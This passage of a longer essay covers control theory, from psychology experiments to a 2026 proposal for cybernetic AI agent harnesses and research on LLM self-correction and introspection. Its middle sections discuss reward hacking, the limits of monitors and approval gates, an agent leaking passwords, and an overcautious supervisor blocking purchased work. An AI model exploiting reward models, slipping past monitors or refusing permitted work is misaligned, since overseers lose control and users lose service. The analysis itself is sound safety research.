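These students answered questions about a stock without controlling one. Someone who misjudges the graph can still fill a bath, because they can watch the water and turn off the tap. The mistake matters more when people can't see the stock or it responds slowly. Cronin and colleagues give the example of greenhouse gases, whose concentration keeps rising while emissions fall, as long as emissions exceed what natural processes remove. Someone using the correlation heuristic would expect the concentration to fall too.

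### The town of Lohhausen

In the best-known German experiment, the psychologist Dietrich Dörner and his colleagues had 48 people each spend ten simulated years as mayor of Lohhausen, a simulated town with more than 2,000 variables. Some towns prospered and others declined badly. Dörner reported that the less successful mayors tended to jump between problems and leave their assumptions untested, while the better ones asked more often why things happened.

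According to Funke (1995), in *Experimental Research on Complex Problem Solving*, the experiment also gave two groups different kinds of strategy training and a control group none. The trained groups considered their training helpful, but all three groups controlled the town equally well. This could mean that short training can't overcome the limits on people's thinking, or that the training taught the wrong things.

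Lohhausen is weaker evidence for a limit than the beer game. It had no benchmark for what a good mayor could achieve, so nobody can say how much of a town's decline was avoidable. Dörner's observations also don't show whether poor thinking caused the decline or the decline kept mayors moving from one crisis to the next.

The study became famous for finding that intelligence tests barely predicted success, but later research has not confirmed this as a general result. In a 2015 meta-analysis of 47 studies, Matthias Stadler, Nicolas Becker and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.43 between intelligence and performance on complex simulated problems. One reason for low correlations in single studies is that scores are often unstable. Funke describes an experiment by Stefan Strohschneider in which people's performance on one simulated system didn't significantly predict their performance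 on another. A person's bad result in one simulation is therefore poor evidence of a general limit on what they can control.

### Running a factory without knowing its rule

*On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge* (Berry and Broadbent, 1984) reports three experiments in which practice improved people's control of a simulated system but not their answers to questions about it. This suggests that control does not depend on having an explicit model, because people with such a model should be able to describe how the system works. Instruction improved people's answers, but it improved their control only when they also had to explain their choices aloud as they worked.

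One of their tasks was a sugar factory in which the player chooses the number of workers each round. With output P in thousands of tons and workers W in hundreds, both from 1 to 12, the rule is

P(next) = 2W − P

On about two-thirds of rounds, the computer also shifts the output up or down by 1. The target is 9, and 8 and 10 also count. Under this rule, the obvious strategy of finding a good workforce and keeping it fails. If output is 6 and the player hires 9 (900 workers) every round, output alternates between 12 and 6, apart from the random shifts.

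A player doesn't need the equation to do well. Once output is near the target, it is enough to hire 8 when output is 7, hire 9 when it is 8, 9 or 10, and hire 10 when it is 11. This policy keeps output between 7 and 11. If shifts up and down are equally likely, output is on target five rounds out of six, and no policy does better. A player could learn these responses by trial and error without knowing why they work.

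This fits the capacity limit, which requires the player's responses to depend on the state of the factory but doesn't require that the player can explain them. A memorised list of responses would also count as a model under the good regulator theorem. The experiment therefore counts against the idea that control requires knowledge people can put into words, which is a much stronger claim than either the capacity limit or the theorem.

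Berry and Broadbent also found that people who controlled the systems better tended to answer fewer questions correctly. Nine of ten correlations between the two were negative, although only one was statistically significant by itself. Some psychologists took this as a sign of two competing ways of learning. Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, offered a simpler explanation. Good controllers stay near the target, so they see little of how the factory behaves elsewhere, and many of the questions are about that behavior.

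An experiment with 38 students tested this. In the second block of 30 rounds, students who had seen more kinds of change in output spent fewer rounds on target (a correlation of −0.40) but answered more questions correctly (0.37). Students correctly answered 56% of questions about changes they had seen, compared with 39% of questions about changes they hadn't.

A second experiment, with 81 students, only partly supported the explanation. Half of the students had a new target in each of three blocks, which made them see more of the factory's behaviour. Buchner and colleagues expected these students to answer more questions correctly than those with a constant target, but they got about 8 of 24 right, compared with about 10 for the constant-target group. Perhaps seeing many changes once each taught them less than seeing a few repeatedly.

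People learned only limited control of the factory. In the first experiment, students were on target in an average of 7.6 of the first 30 rounds and about 9 of the next 30, an improvement small enough to be due to chance. The best policy would average about 25 out of 30. Practice without understanding can produce some control, but someone who knew the rule and had time to apply it would do far better.

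### Cancelling a disturbance that nobody sees

The engineer William Powers argued that people often control things well without knowing what is disturbing them. His 1973 book set out perceptual control theory, in which people vary their actions to keep their perceptions at the values they want. A driver in gusty wind, for example, can stay in the lane by steering whenever the car looks out of position, without measuring the wind.

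Powers and the psychologist Richard Marken tested this with tracking tasks. A person moves a handle to keep a cursor on a target, while a computer adds a slowly varying disturbance that never appears on the screen:

cursor = handle + disturbance

After some practice, the handle's movements are almost a mirror image of the hidden disturbance, with a correlation typically close to −1. The cursor stays near the target, and its position has little correlation with either the handle's movements or the disturbance. In an experiment published in 1980, Marken had people do the task twice with the same disturbance. Their handle movements were nearly the same in both runs, but the cursor's small movements around the target were not. He concluded that people weren't reacting to each cursor position as a stimulus that determined their next movement.

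A simple controller can do the same. Suppose that at each step it moves the handle by half the cursor's distance from the target, in the opposite direction. If a constant disturbance shifts the cursor 4 mm to the right, the error shrinks from 4 mm to 2, then 1, then 0.5, while the handle approaches a position 4 mm to the left of where it started. Like the integrator in the draughty room, the controller ends up matching the disturbance without sensing it separately.

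The person cancels the disturbance without violating Ashby's law, meeting its capacity limit through memory and feedback. The sequence of cursor positions carries information about the disturbance, even though individual positions seem to carry none. The handle position is the sum of all the person's past corrections, so random jitter tends to cancel out while the effect of a lasting push builds up. If the handle and disturbance both follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions and their correlation is −0.99, the handle carries about 2.8 bits of information about the disturbance at any moment.

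The method works less well if the disturbance changes too quickly. People take roughly a fifth of a second to respond to what they see, and they can't cancel irregular movements faster than about one or two cycles a second. But they can learn a regular wave and follow it with almost no lag, which shows that they predict it. People therefore use a model of the disturbance when it has a pattern to learn, though they can manage slower disturbances without a model.

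Delay also separates the tracking task from the beer game. If the simple controller receives the cursor's position three steps late, then after the same 4 mm push it keeps correcting an error it has already removed. The cursor swings 5 mm to the left, then 6 mm to the right, and the swings keep growing. Smaller corrections could prevent this, but they would slow the response. Alternatively, the controller could store the corrections whose effects haven't yet shown up in its input and subtract them from the error, as a beer game player does with β = 1. Once the push showed up in its input, the error would again shrink from 4 mm to 2, 1 and 0.5. That memory is a small model of the delay, and it lets the controller respond quickly without becoming unstable.

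People can also change their rule while tracking. In a later experiment, Marken and Powers reversed the connection between handle and cursor without warning. For about half a second, people kept moving the handle the old way, which drove the cursor further from the target. They then reversed their response, a correction Sperry's newts could not make.

The tracking experiments used few people and simple tasks, so they don't show that all behaviour works this way. Beer game players also try to keep something they perceive, their stock, near a target level. They do it badly because they can't see the results of their orders for several weeks.

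### Structure or lack of practice

Most of these experiments tested people who were new to the task. Beer game players usually played once, after each putting $1 into a pot for the winning team. Their results show that they used poor rules, but not that they couldn't use better ones. A rule is part of a regulator's structure while the regulator uses it, so a poor rule can limit control even if an hour of teaching would change it.

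Training provides the most direct test of whether the error is permanent. In *Does Formal System Dynamics Training Improve People's Understanding of Accumulation?*, Sterman studied MIT graduate students who took an introductory course on stocks, flows and feedback. After the course they did better on accumulation problems, and fewer used the correlation heuristic, so the error wasn't permanent, at least for these students. Reaction time is a better candidate for a fixed limit, because practice shortens it only a little and teaching can't remove it.

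Experimenters can also compare how well people understand a system with how well they control it. Funke describes data from Horst Müller, who tested people on two occasions and found that those who had identified a system's relations more accurately also controlled it much better. This seems to conflict with Berry and Broadbent's results, but the tasks differ. The sugar factory has one input and one output, so a player can get by with a few memorised responses. When several inputs affect several outputs, a player would have to memorise many more responses, and knowing which input affects which output helps greatly.

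A correlation like Müller's doesn't prove that understanding improves control, since able or motivated people may do well at both. In 2010, Natassia Goode and Jens Beckmann addressed this by giving people different amounts of information about how a simulated system's variables were connected. Those who received more information controlled the system better. Because the experimenters decided who received it, this is better evidence that an inaccurate model limits control, at least in an unfamiliar system with several connected variables. It is also evidence that giving people a better model can lift that limit.

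## Proposals to build AI systems on these ideas

Beer game players have to be taught to account for beer they have ordered but not yet received, whereas an engineer can change an AI agent's structure directly by adding a tool, a longer memory or a program that checks its work. Wang and colleagues want cybernetics to guide such changes, because they think developers now assemble agents by trial and error. They follow Qian Xuesen, whose 1954 book *Engineering Cybernetics* dealt with building reliable systems from unreliable parts. In an agent, the language model is the unreliable part, so reliability has to come largely from the harness, the ordinary software that gives the model instructions, runs the tools it calls and returns the results.

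Wang and colleagues turn six cybernetic laws into six design principles. An agent should respond to the results of its actions, have enough variety for its task, retain its goal, test its beliefs about its environment, regulate its own reasoning, and keep useless text out of its context (the text the model uses to choose an action). The principles on variety and reasoning are the most relevant to whether a regulator's structure limits what it can control.

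### The variety condition

Wang and colleagues state the variety principle as

min(V(O), V(I)) ≥ V(W)

V(O) is the variety of the agent's outputs, including tool calls, text and requests for help. V(I) is the variety of its internal states, and V(W) is the variety of its environment. The smaller of V(O) and V(I) limits what the agent can control, just as either a coarse sensor or a short list of responses could limit the regulator in the six-hour clock game.

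An agent that can only edit text can't install a missing software library, however well it understands the error message. An agent whose memory records only "the build failed" can't choose between twenty commands that each fix a different cause. Wang and colleagues add that the number of tools is a poor guide to output variety, because agents can combine tools. Five tools that an agent can use in any order, with repeats, allow 125 different three-step sequences, while twenty tools allow only 20 responses if the agent can use just one tool once.

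No agent could meet the condition if it were taken literally. Suppose a language model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and a context of 100,000 tokens. Its context has a variety of about 1.6 million bits, while a one-terabyte disk has 8 trillion. Agents can still edit files on such disks because hardly any of the differences between possible disk contents matter to the task. As with the general slogan about matching variety, an engineer first has to list the situations that need different responses, which is the hard part, and the formula doesn't help with it.

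A large repertoire also takes effort to search. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend that an agent normally work with a small set of actions suited to the task and turn to the full set only when the small one fails. On a command line, for example, it might have separate levels for single commands, chains of commands and whole scripts.

### Regulating its own reasoning

Wang and colleagues hold that a sufficiently autonomous agent must monitor and regulate its own inference as well as its actions. Their formula for R′, which selects a rule based on a record of performance, does not specify what an engineer should build. The paper's examples consist of detecting loops, checking calibration, handing over to a person and changing strategy.

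The harness can detect loops by logging actions and results and comparing recent entries. It can also check calibration (how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results) with the same two counters a simpler regulator would use.

Handing over means the agent stops and asks a person when it reaches the limit of its competence or is about to do something risky. Wang and colleagues recognise that frequent requests would make the person a bottleneck, and suggest that the agent could learn from operators when to ask. That could go wrong if a tired operator approves everything, because the agent would learn to ask less often.

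These checks regulate the agent only if they lead to a change. If an alarm signals that an agent editing a large program may be stuck in a loop, the harness might require it to reproduce the fault in a ten-line program before editing further.

Wang and colleagues propose specific rules for programming agents. Every 20 to 50 steps, the harness puts the original specification back into the context, along with lists of what is finished, pending and broken. After a failed test, it rejects any edit without a diagnosis that names the test, the cause and the planned fix. The harness can easily check that a diagnosis is present, but not that the edit follows from it. A model could write a sensible diagnosis and then repeat its old edit, so the rule also needs a loop detector.

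### An agent about to delete a directory

The paper's most concrete proposal is a rule for computer commands. The harness sorts each command into one of three classes:

- **Read:** run it.
- **Recoverable:** run it if the agent's confidence is above a threshold.
- **Destructive:** run it only if the agent's confidence is above a much higher threshold and a person approves.

Suppose a server's disk is full, and an agent assigned to free up space is about to run `rm -rf old_data`, which on Unix systems deletes the `old_data` directory and everything in it. Wang and colleagues don't give values for the thresholds, so this example uses 0.8 and 0.99.

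The agent first lists the directory's contents and measures its size. These are read commands, so the harness runs them at once. Moving the directory to another disk would be recoverable, and the harness would allow it at a confidence of 0.9. Deleting it is destructive, so confidence alone is never enough to allow it. At 0.9, the harness refuses without consulting anyone. If further checks raise the agent's confidence to 0.995, the harness requires a dry run and shows a person the list of what the command would delete. That person may notice that `old_data` holds the only copy of last year's invoices.

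Sorting the commands is difficult. Deleting a directory can be undone only if a backup exists, but the command is the same either way. A harness that sorts commands by name would miss a deletion inside a script called `tidy.sh`. Reading can also do harm, because an agent that opens a file of passwords then has them in its context and could send them to a stranger in a later web request.

The rule for recoverable commands also depends on good calibration. If the agent is right only 70% of the time when it reports 95% confidence, about 30 of every 100 commands it runs at that level will be mistakes, instead of 5. Someone has to notice these mistakes before they can undo them.

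Wang and colleagues present the rule as an example of second-order regulation. The agent's estimate of its own confidence is a small self-model, but the rule only filters individual actions, much as a cut-out switches off a heater at 30 °C. It never changes how the agent reasons.

### Watching a research agent's searches

Wang and colleagues describe a research agent that gets stuck without repeating itself exactly. It keeps retrieving the same cluster of papers, which cite one another, and favours evidence for the hypothesis it already holds. They propose a monitor that calculates the entropy of the agent's recent queries and of its sources. If either falls too low, or the share of confirming evidence rises too high, the harness prompts the agent to try new vocabulary, look for contrary evidence and consider analogies from other fields.

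The result depends on which queries count as the same. Suppose the monitor groups the last eight queries by topic. Two queries on each of four topics have an entropy of 2 bits, while seven on one topic and one on another have about 0.54 bits, low enough that it might set off the alarm. But if the monitor treats every change of wording as a new query, eight versions of the same question have an entropy of 3 bits, the maximum for eight queries. As with Ashby's semaphore, the variety depends on the distinctions the observer draws. Wang and colleagues don't specify how to group the queries, and a bad grouping would make the monitor useless.

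They also propose a monitor for drift, which flags any query that is too unlike the original question. Their example is an agent that starts with the theoretical limits of language models' reasoning and ends up studying benchmarks for prompt-writing. The two monitors can conflict, since an agent that looks for an analogy in biology in response to the diversity monitor may set off the drift monitor with its next search. The thresholds have to allow queries that are close to the original question but not to one another. Even then, narrow searching is sometimes sensible, such as when an agent is checking one figure in one paper.

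### A reward model as a regulator

Wang and colleagues also apply second-order regulation to how developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers. Developers train a reward model to predict which answer people will prefer, then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Wang and colleagues treat the reward model as R′ and the language model's way of choosing outputs as the regulator it governs. They infer that the reward model's quality limits how far the system can improve, and that work on the reward model is therefore likely to improve the system more than the same effort put into enlarging the language model.

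The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because a reward model only gives scores, like the relay in the homeostat that closes when a magnet has turned too far. The training algorithm changes the rule, so R′ has to include both. Developers can also do without a separate reward model. In direct preference optimization, which Wang and colleagues cite in their account of RLHF, the algorithm adjusts the language model directly from people's comparisons.

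A more serious omission is that the regulated system adapts to its regulator. Training favours whatever scores well, including answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect in 2022. They used one large reward model in place of human judgement and trained other reward models to imitate it. As they optimised answers harder against an imitation, the imitation's scores kept rising, but the original's rose and then fell. Improvement therefore depends on both the reward model's accuracy and how hard developers optimise against it.

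RLHF training also normally ends before people use the language model, and the reward model usually doesn't run afterwards. RLHF can make loops less likely, but it can't detect when an agent is in one. It therefore can't replace the monitors that Wang and colleagues recommend.

Wang and colleagues also say little about the people who produce the scores. If raters prefer answers that sound confident, a reward model that predicts their preferences perfectly can still train a language model to be overconfident. Wang and colleagues call for better ways to collect feedback and want the reward model to be faithful to the true objective, but somebody has to decide what that objective is, choose the raters and write their instructions. The formula for R′ leaves out these people, whom von Foerster's second-order cybernetics would include.

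### Agents that already detect loops

The position paper reports no experiments. Its main claim about existing software is that self-monitoring is absent from all three domains it examines. Wang and colleagues write that programming agents don't detect that their edits keep failing, computer-use agents don't detect that their clicks have no effect, and research agents don't detect that their queries have become alike. In all three domains, Wang and colleagues consider monitoring the most valuable improvement and the one that requires the fewest resources.

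The claim was already untrue for programming agents when the paper appeared in May 2026. OpenHands, an open-source programming agent, has a "stuck detector" that searches its log for patterns such as the same action with the same result four times, the same action with an error three times, or two actions that keep alternating. Google released Gemini CLI, a programming agent for the command line, in June 2025 and soon added a loop detector. The detector looks for five identical tool calls in a row and for repeated passages of text, and in long runs it also uses a language model to check whether the agent is still making progress. Both agents run shell commands, which Wang and colleagues count as computer use, so the claim is too broad for computer use as well.

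These detectors cover only part of what Wang and colleagues want. A test for identical calls misses an agent that renames a variable in each failed edit. It also wouldn't catch a research agent that keeps rewording one query, so the paper's complaint is more plausible for research agents. When a detector does raise an alarm, the usual response is to stop or involve the user, which doesn't necessarily give the agent a better strategy.

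Wang and colleagues overstate when they write that simple statistics on the action log would detect every failure of self-regulation. One failure they list is an agent that clicks "Confirm Delete" as readily as "Next". Its first wrong click may destroy the data, and the earlier clicks may show no pattern that warns of it.

### Would larger models be enough?

Wang and colleagues consider the objection that larger models, trained with more data and computing power, will solve these problems anyway. They reply that scaling improves the model's mapping from context to action, while cybernetics deals with the architecture around the model, including its feedback, goals and flow of information.

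That is a good answer where the model lacks information or a tool, because no language model can respond to a test result that the harness never passes to it. The answer is weaker for feedback blindness, where the result is already in the context and the model fails to use it. A better model may use the result without any special rule, and then a compulsory diagnosis would only slow the agent down. Experiments would have to show which failures persist as models improve.

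Wang and colleagues answer the objection that their ideas aren't new by arguing that existing methods such as RLHF and stored memories support their case, because cybernetics explains why these methods work. They claim to add a systematic organisation and to expose gaps. But almost any successful agent contains some feedback, so explaining its success afterwards is weak evidence for the theory. Engineers have also built loop detectors, which shows that they could find one of the gaps without this paper.

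Wang and colleagues rank their principles for practical use, with feedback first, self-regulation second, and variety and testing beliefs about the environment last. Someone could test this ranking by adding the corresponding features to an agent one at a time. A correct prediction would strengthen the case for these ideas. Wang and colleagues call their recommendations specific and falsifiable, but they leave most of the thresholds open. Unless someone sets these before a trial, a defender can blame any failure on a badly chosen threshold.

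### Other designs and other meanings of "second-order"

Several other proposals apply cybernetic ideas to AI. Mick Ashby's *Problems with Abstract Observers and Advantages of a Model-Centric Cybernetics Paradigm* describes an ethical supervisor, and Sileno proposes "normware" as a level of design alongside hardware and software. *Towards Open Complex Human—AI Agents Collaboration System for Problem-Solving and Knowledge Management* (Wu and Or, 2025) presents a three-layer design called HE²-Net. Johnson's doctoral thesis, *Measuring the Machine* (2026), applies cybernetic ideas to how people evaluate AI. Her framework, MaSH Loops, traces how machines, societies and humans influence one another.

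The table compares what each would mean for the agent that wants to delete `old_data`.

| Proposal | Meaning of "second-order" | What an engineer would add | Effect on the deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent cybernetics | One regulator changes another's rules | Monitors that read the agent's log | Needs high confidence and a person's approval |
| Ethical supervisor | A regulator has a model of itself; a third order adds acceptable conduct | A separate part that predicts outcomes and can veto actions | Blocked if the predicted outcome is unacceptable |
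| Normware | A higher level of control chooses the lower level's goal | Ranked goals and a way to appeal | Blocked if keeping records outranks freeing space |
| HE²-Net | Control of control, and an observer inside the system | A formal map of who can trigger what, with a layer that reorganises the agents | Can be made to wait for a person's approval |
| MaSH Loops | The observer is part of what is studied | Tests with many wordings, and a record of the evaluators' choices | None directly; tests show how the wording of the task affects it |

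Mick Ashby imagines his supervisor as a generic part that manufacturers could add to any AI system with a self-model. Because the supervisor judges outcomes rather than types of command, it could stop a deletion hidden in `tidy.sh` and allow one where a backup exists. However, it predicts those outcomes using the agent's own model of the world. If that model wrongly predicts that `old_data` contains only temporary files, the supervisor will approve the deletion. The supervisor should therefore have its own source of information.

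The supervisor's rules could also be too demanding. Mick Ashby suggests that they could include a duty to help people in need, as in Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to let humans come to harm through inaction. He accepts that this would in theory oblige a robot to try to cure world hunger, poverty, homelessness and war. A supervisor that enforced the duty strictly would keep blocking the work people bought the robot to do.

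Mick Ashby nevertheless thinks that writing acceptable conduct down as ranked rules is "not a particularly challenging problem". Sileno disagrees about formal rules in general, arguing that nobody can ever be sure a formalisation is right and that policy-makers may be unable or unwilling to state all their aims. He concludes that designers should expect errors and give people with the proper authority a way to overrule the system. Mick Ashby would also leave the rules in human hands, so the two differ mainly over how much correction the rules will need.

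Sileno's normware covers anything in a computer system that sets or expresses a norm, including a trained classifier. Suppose an office uses a classifier to sort applications for housing benefit, and the law then changes. The classifier will keep sorting applications the way it learned from old cases. Sileno calls the most common machine-learning architectures essentially first-order because they have no proper feedback to detect such a mismatch. In his second-order design, a strategic goal selects a tactical goal, which in turn selects an action. The office's strategic goal might be to follow current law. A change in the law would then give the classifier a new task.

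Wang and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, nobody had formally required agents to revise their goals when ordinary corrections keep failing. Sileno's earlier design already has a higher level that replaces the lower level's goal, though it doesn't specify repeated failure as the trigger.

Sileno also allows strategic goals to compete, so the system needs a way to settle conflicts. He points out that when a system has a duty to do something it is also prohibited from doing, doing nothing is not neutral, because it obeys the prohibition. In the disk example, doing nothing would preserve the invoices but might leave the server unable to work.

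Wu and Or base their design on Petri nets, diagrams in which "places" hold tokens and "transitions" use them up and produce new ones. A transition can fire only if its input places hold the tokens it needs. An engineer could make deletion a transition with two input places, one that receives a token when the agent asks to delete and one that receives a token when a person approves. Wu and Or also treat new beliefs as provisional until the agent has checked them, so the agent could not immediately make routine use of the belief that nobody needs `old_data`.

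A meta-level above the agents tracks their performance and resource use. It can switch the whole system between exploring new methods and using known ones, or merge and split agents. Wu and Or compare this meta-level to von Foerster's observer because it observes a system it belongs to, but a thermostat's self-test circuit does the same. Their net has places for the people who work with the agents, but not for the modeller who decided what to monitor and when to merge. The design is mainly an example of second-order regulation.

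A Petri net lets engineers look for some faults before they run the system. They might find, for instance, that the agent waits for approval while the person waits for the agent's report. The net can't show whether the language model will give good answers or when to reorganise the agents. Wu and Or note that some designs merge agents under heavy load while others split them. Their framework can express either policy.

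Johnson comes closest to von Foerster's meaning, because she puts the evaluators inside the system they evaluate. She also draws on third-order cybernetics, by which she means questioning norms and power structures rather than adding Mick Ashby's model of acceptable conduct. In her view, a prompt is part of the measuring apparatus. In 2022, she asked Google's language model LaMDA about family, and its answers diverged when she replaced "important" with "not important" or "unimportant".

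Her World Values Benchmark uses questions from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about subjects such as religion and freedom. The method asks a language model each question in several wordings and calculates the probability of each possible answer. It then averages these probabilities across the wordings, corrects for any general tendency to favour certain answers, and compares the result with the spread of answers in each country. If a model gives the answer "important" a probability of 80% under one wording and 40% under another, the average is 60%, whereas a test with a single prompt would give only one of the two figures.

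Johnson argues that such variation is evidence about a participatory system, not noise. Averaging hides some of that evidence, so an engineer should also report the range. She compares prompting to measurement in quantum physics, where the outcome is inseparable from how someone measures it, though she doesn't claim that language models are quantum systems. The analogy overstates the evaluator's role. If the model and its settings stay the same, a given prompt produces the same probabilities whoever types it. Evaluators choose which of the model's many responses to examine.

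That choice can still affect later models, because developers may train their systems to do well on what evaluators measure. It also matters for the monitors that Wang and colleagues recommend. A monitoring threshold that works for one wording may be wrong for another, so an engineer could ask the same agent to "make room", "tidy the disk" and "delete what we don't need", and count how often it tries to remove `old_data` under each.

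## Whether AI agents can monitor and correct their own reasoning

Several groups of researchers have measured how well language models check their own work, as Wang and colleagues want agents to do. If a model misses its own error and more training fixes the problem, the limit was in its training. If the model succeeds once it receives a test result or other new evidence, it lacked information. A failure that persists after both changes is more likely to reflect a limit of the model's structure.

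### Correcting an answer without feedback

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review the answer and then answer again. On 200 grade-school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge fell much further, from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review.

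Earlier studies reported gains from the same method, but they used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. With that help, GPT-4's accuracy rose to 97.5% on the maths problems and GPT-3.5's to 89.7% on the everyday ones. Even feedback that only marks an answer right or wrong helps a lot here, because it stops the model from replacing a correct answer and, on a multiple-choice question, also eliminates an option. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models couldn't properly judge their own reasoning.

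A model might miss an error because it doesn't know better or because it doesn't use what it knows. To separate these, Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted the same error in two places. In one version, the model's own unfinished reply contained the error, such as "The answer is 3" for 1 + 1. In the other, the user's message contained it. Tsui defines the blind spot as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply)/(accuracy with the error in the user's message)

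A model's blind spot is the percentage drop in its correction rate when errors are in its own reply rather than in the user's message. For example, a model that corrects 80% of errors in the user's message but only 20% of the same errors in its own reply has a blind spot of 75%. The average was 64.5% across 14 open-source models without special training in long reasoning, so these models often failed to correct errors in their own replies that they could correct in a user's message.

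Training explains much of this blind spot. Tsui counted words such as "wait" and "however" in training examples. In ordinary collections, the typical example had none. In two collections written by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, the typical example had 30 in one and 170 in the other. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of these two collections cut its blind spot by 76%. Reasoning models had almost no blind spot.

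Adding the word "Wait" after the planted error cut the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without any training. A program that adds this word to every answer would be about the simplest second regulator possible. However, every test item began with an error, so the experiment doesn't show how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a correct answer.

Planted errors are also easier to catch than natural ones. When Tsui presented models' own errors to them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. The models may not have known enough to catch the rest. The size of the blind spot is in dispute. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that a range of open models often corrected errors planted in their own reasoning, even without training in long reasoning.

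Reasoning models visibly check their work, but the checks seldom change the answer. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined what eight of these models wrote after first reaching an answer to problems from five maths datasets. More than 90% of the checks confirmed the existing answer, and usually fewer than 2% corrected a wrong one. The checks made up 17% to 48% of the text each model generated but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

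This is compatible with Tsui's finding that reasoning models have almost no blind spot. These models may correct many slips before reaching a first answer, and Kang and colleagues counted only the corrections made after it. They also trained two ordinary models on reasoning that contained either one or six candidate answers. The longer examples raised the accuracy of first answers by 3.75 points but increased the gain from later corrections by only 0.3 points.

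### When a second attempt helps

A second attempt can repair wrong answers but also spoil right ones. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, expresses the balance as

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × recovery rate − a × harm rate

Here a is the accuracy of the first answers, the recovery rate is the share of wrong answers that the model corrects, and the harm rate is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. Llama-3.1-70B first got 89% of a set of yes-or-no reading questions right, then corrected 35% of its wrong answers and made 5.4% of its right ones wrong. Because it started with many more right answers than wrong ones, it made 159 answers wrong and corrected only 122, so its accuracy fell by 1.1 points.

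The smaller Llama-3.1-8B also corrected 35% of its wrong answers on GSM8K and changed 19% of its right answers to wrong ones. Its accuracy still rose by 25.5 percentage points because only 17% of its first answers were right. That 17% is suspiciously low, since Meta, the model's developer, reported about 84% on the same test when the model wrote out its working. Much of the gain may therefore come from a second chance to do the calculation. Huang and colleagues had already found that a better initial prompt could turn an apparent gain from self-correction into a loss.

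Zhang tested 29 open models in all. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on the reading questions, 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and 9 of 26 on questions about inferring causes from correlations.

Whether self-correction helps depends as much on the task as on the model. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) compared self-correction on logic puzzles and on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. In the puzzles, the model had to set each variable to true or false so that a formula was true. The table gives percentages of all questions.

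| Model | Task | Right at first | Right after revision | Repaired | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | Logic puzzles | 34.6 | 65.0 | 32.5 | 2.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Logic puzzles | 75.6 | 93.6 | 17.9 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Logic puzzles | 97.0 | 100 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Expert questions | 11.0 | 13.5 | 11.0 | 8.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Expert questions | 13.5 | 20.0 | 15.0 | 8.5 |
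| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Expert questions | 34.2 | 35.4 | 10.6 | 9.3 |

A logic puzzle is hard to solve but easy to check, because the model can substitute its answer into the formula. Checking the answer to an expert question takes the same knowledge as finding it, so the question itself gives the model no such feedback. On expert questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed more than three-quarters of its few right answers to wrong ones, which looks more like guessing again than finding mistakes.

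Models' blind spot for planted errors came mainly from their training, and reasoning models have largely overcome it. On questions that a model can't check, the main limit is missing information, and a stronger model doesn't remove that limit. Gemini 2.5 Pro still made almost as many answers wrong as it corrected. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites a study by Li in which stronger models corrected their own errors at a lower rate than weaker ones, because the errors they still made were deeper. More training can still improve checking. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), even small models judged their own solutions much more accurately after practice at verification.

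### Noticing a change in internal state

A model can review its answer by reading the text, as an outsider could. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026), who works at Anthropic, tested whether the company's models could also report on their activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. To get a pattern that represented a concept such as "dust", he recorded a model's activations when it was about to discuss that word and subtracted the average for other words. He then added the pattern to the model's activations while asking whether it detected an "injected thought".

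A report counted as a success only if the model said it noticed something before it mentioned the injected concept, because after that it could have inferred the injection by reading its own output. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials with the most effective settings. It never reported an injection in the 100 trials without one, and the injections didn't make it say "yes" more often to unrelated questions.

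A monitor this reliable would give trustworthy alarms, but its silence would be only weak evidence that no concept had been injected. Suppose researchers inject a concept in half the trials, and the model detects 20% of these injections without false alarms. In 100 trials, it would stay silent in 40 with an injection and 50 without, so a silent trial would still have a 44% chance of containing an injection.

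The question also gave the model a strong hint, and a working agent wouldn't get such a warning about a fault. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a follow-up study, even tells the model in its prompt that half the trials will contain an injection. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", just 2 of 50 responses to injections suggested that the model had noticed the concept.

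Other researchers have found similar signs in open models. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports them in versions of Qwen and Llama, but giving the models a document about introspection improved the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and cut that of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from 75.2% to 37.9%. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) also found that results depended heavily on the prompt, although some evidence of introspection survived its controls. The effect is therefore not confined to Anthropic's models, but a single percentage can't describe how well a model introspects.

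Training has some influence on whether models detect injections. None of the models that Lindsey tested before post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, detected injections more often than it raised false alarms. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the newest models in the study, did best, but among the others, greater general ability didn't reliably bring better introspection. The missed injections don't establish a structural limit. Breuer's theorem rules out distinguishing every state of a system from inside it, but detecting one planted pattern requires far less.

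### Confidence during long tasks

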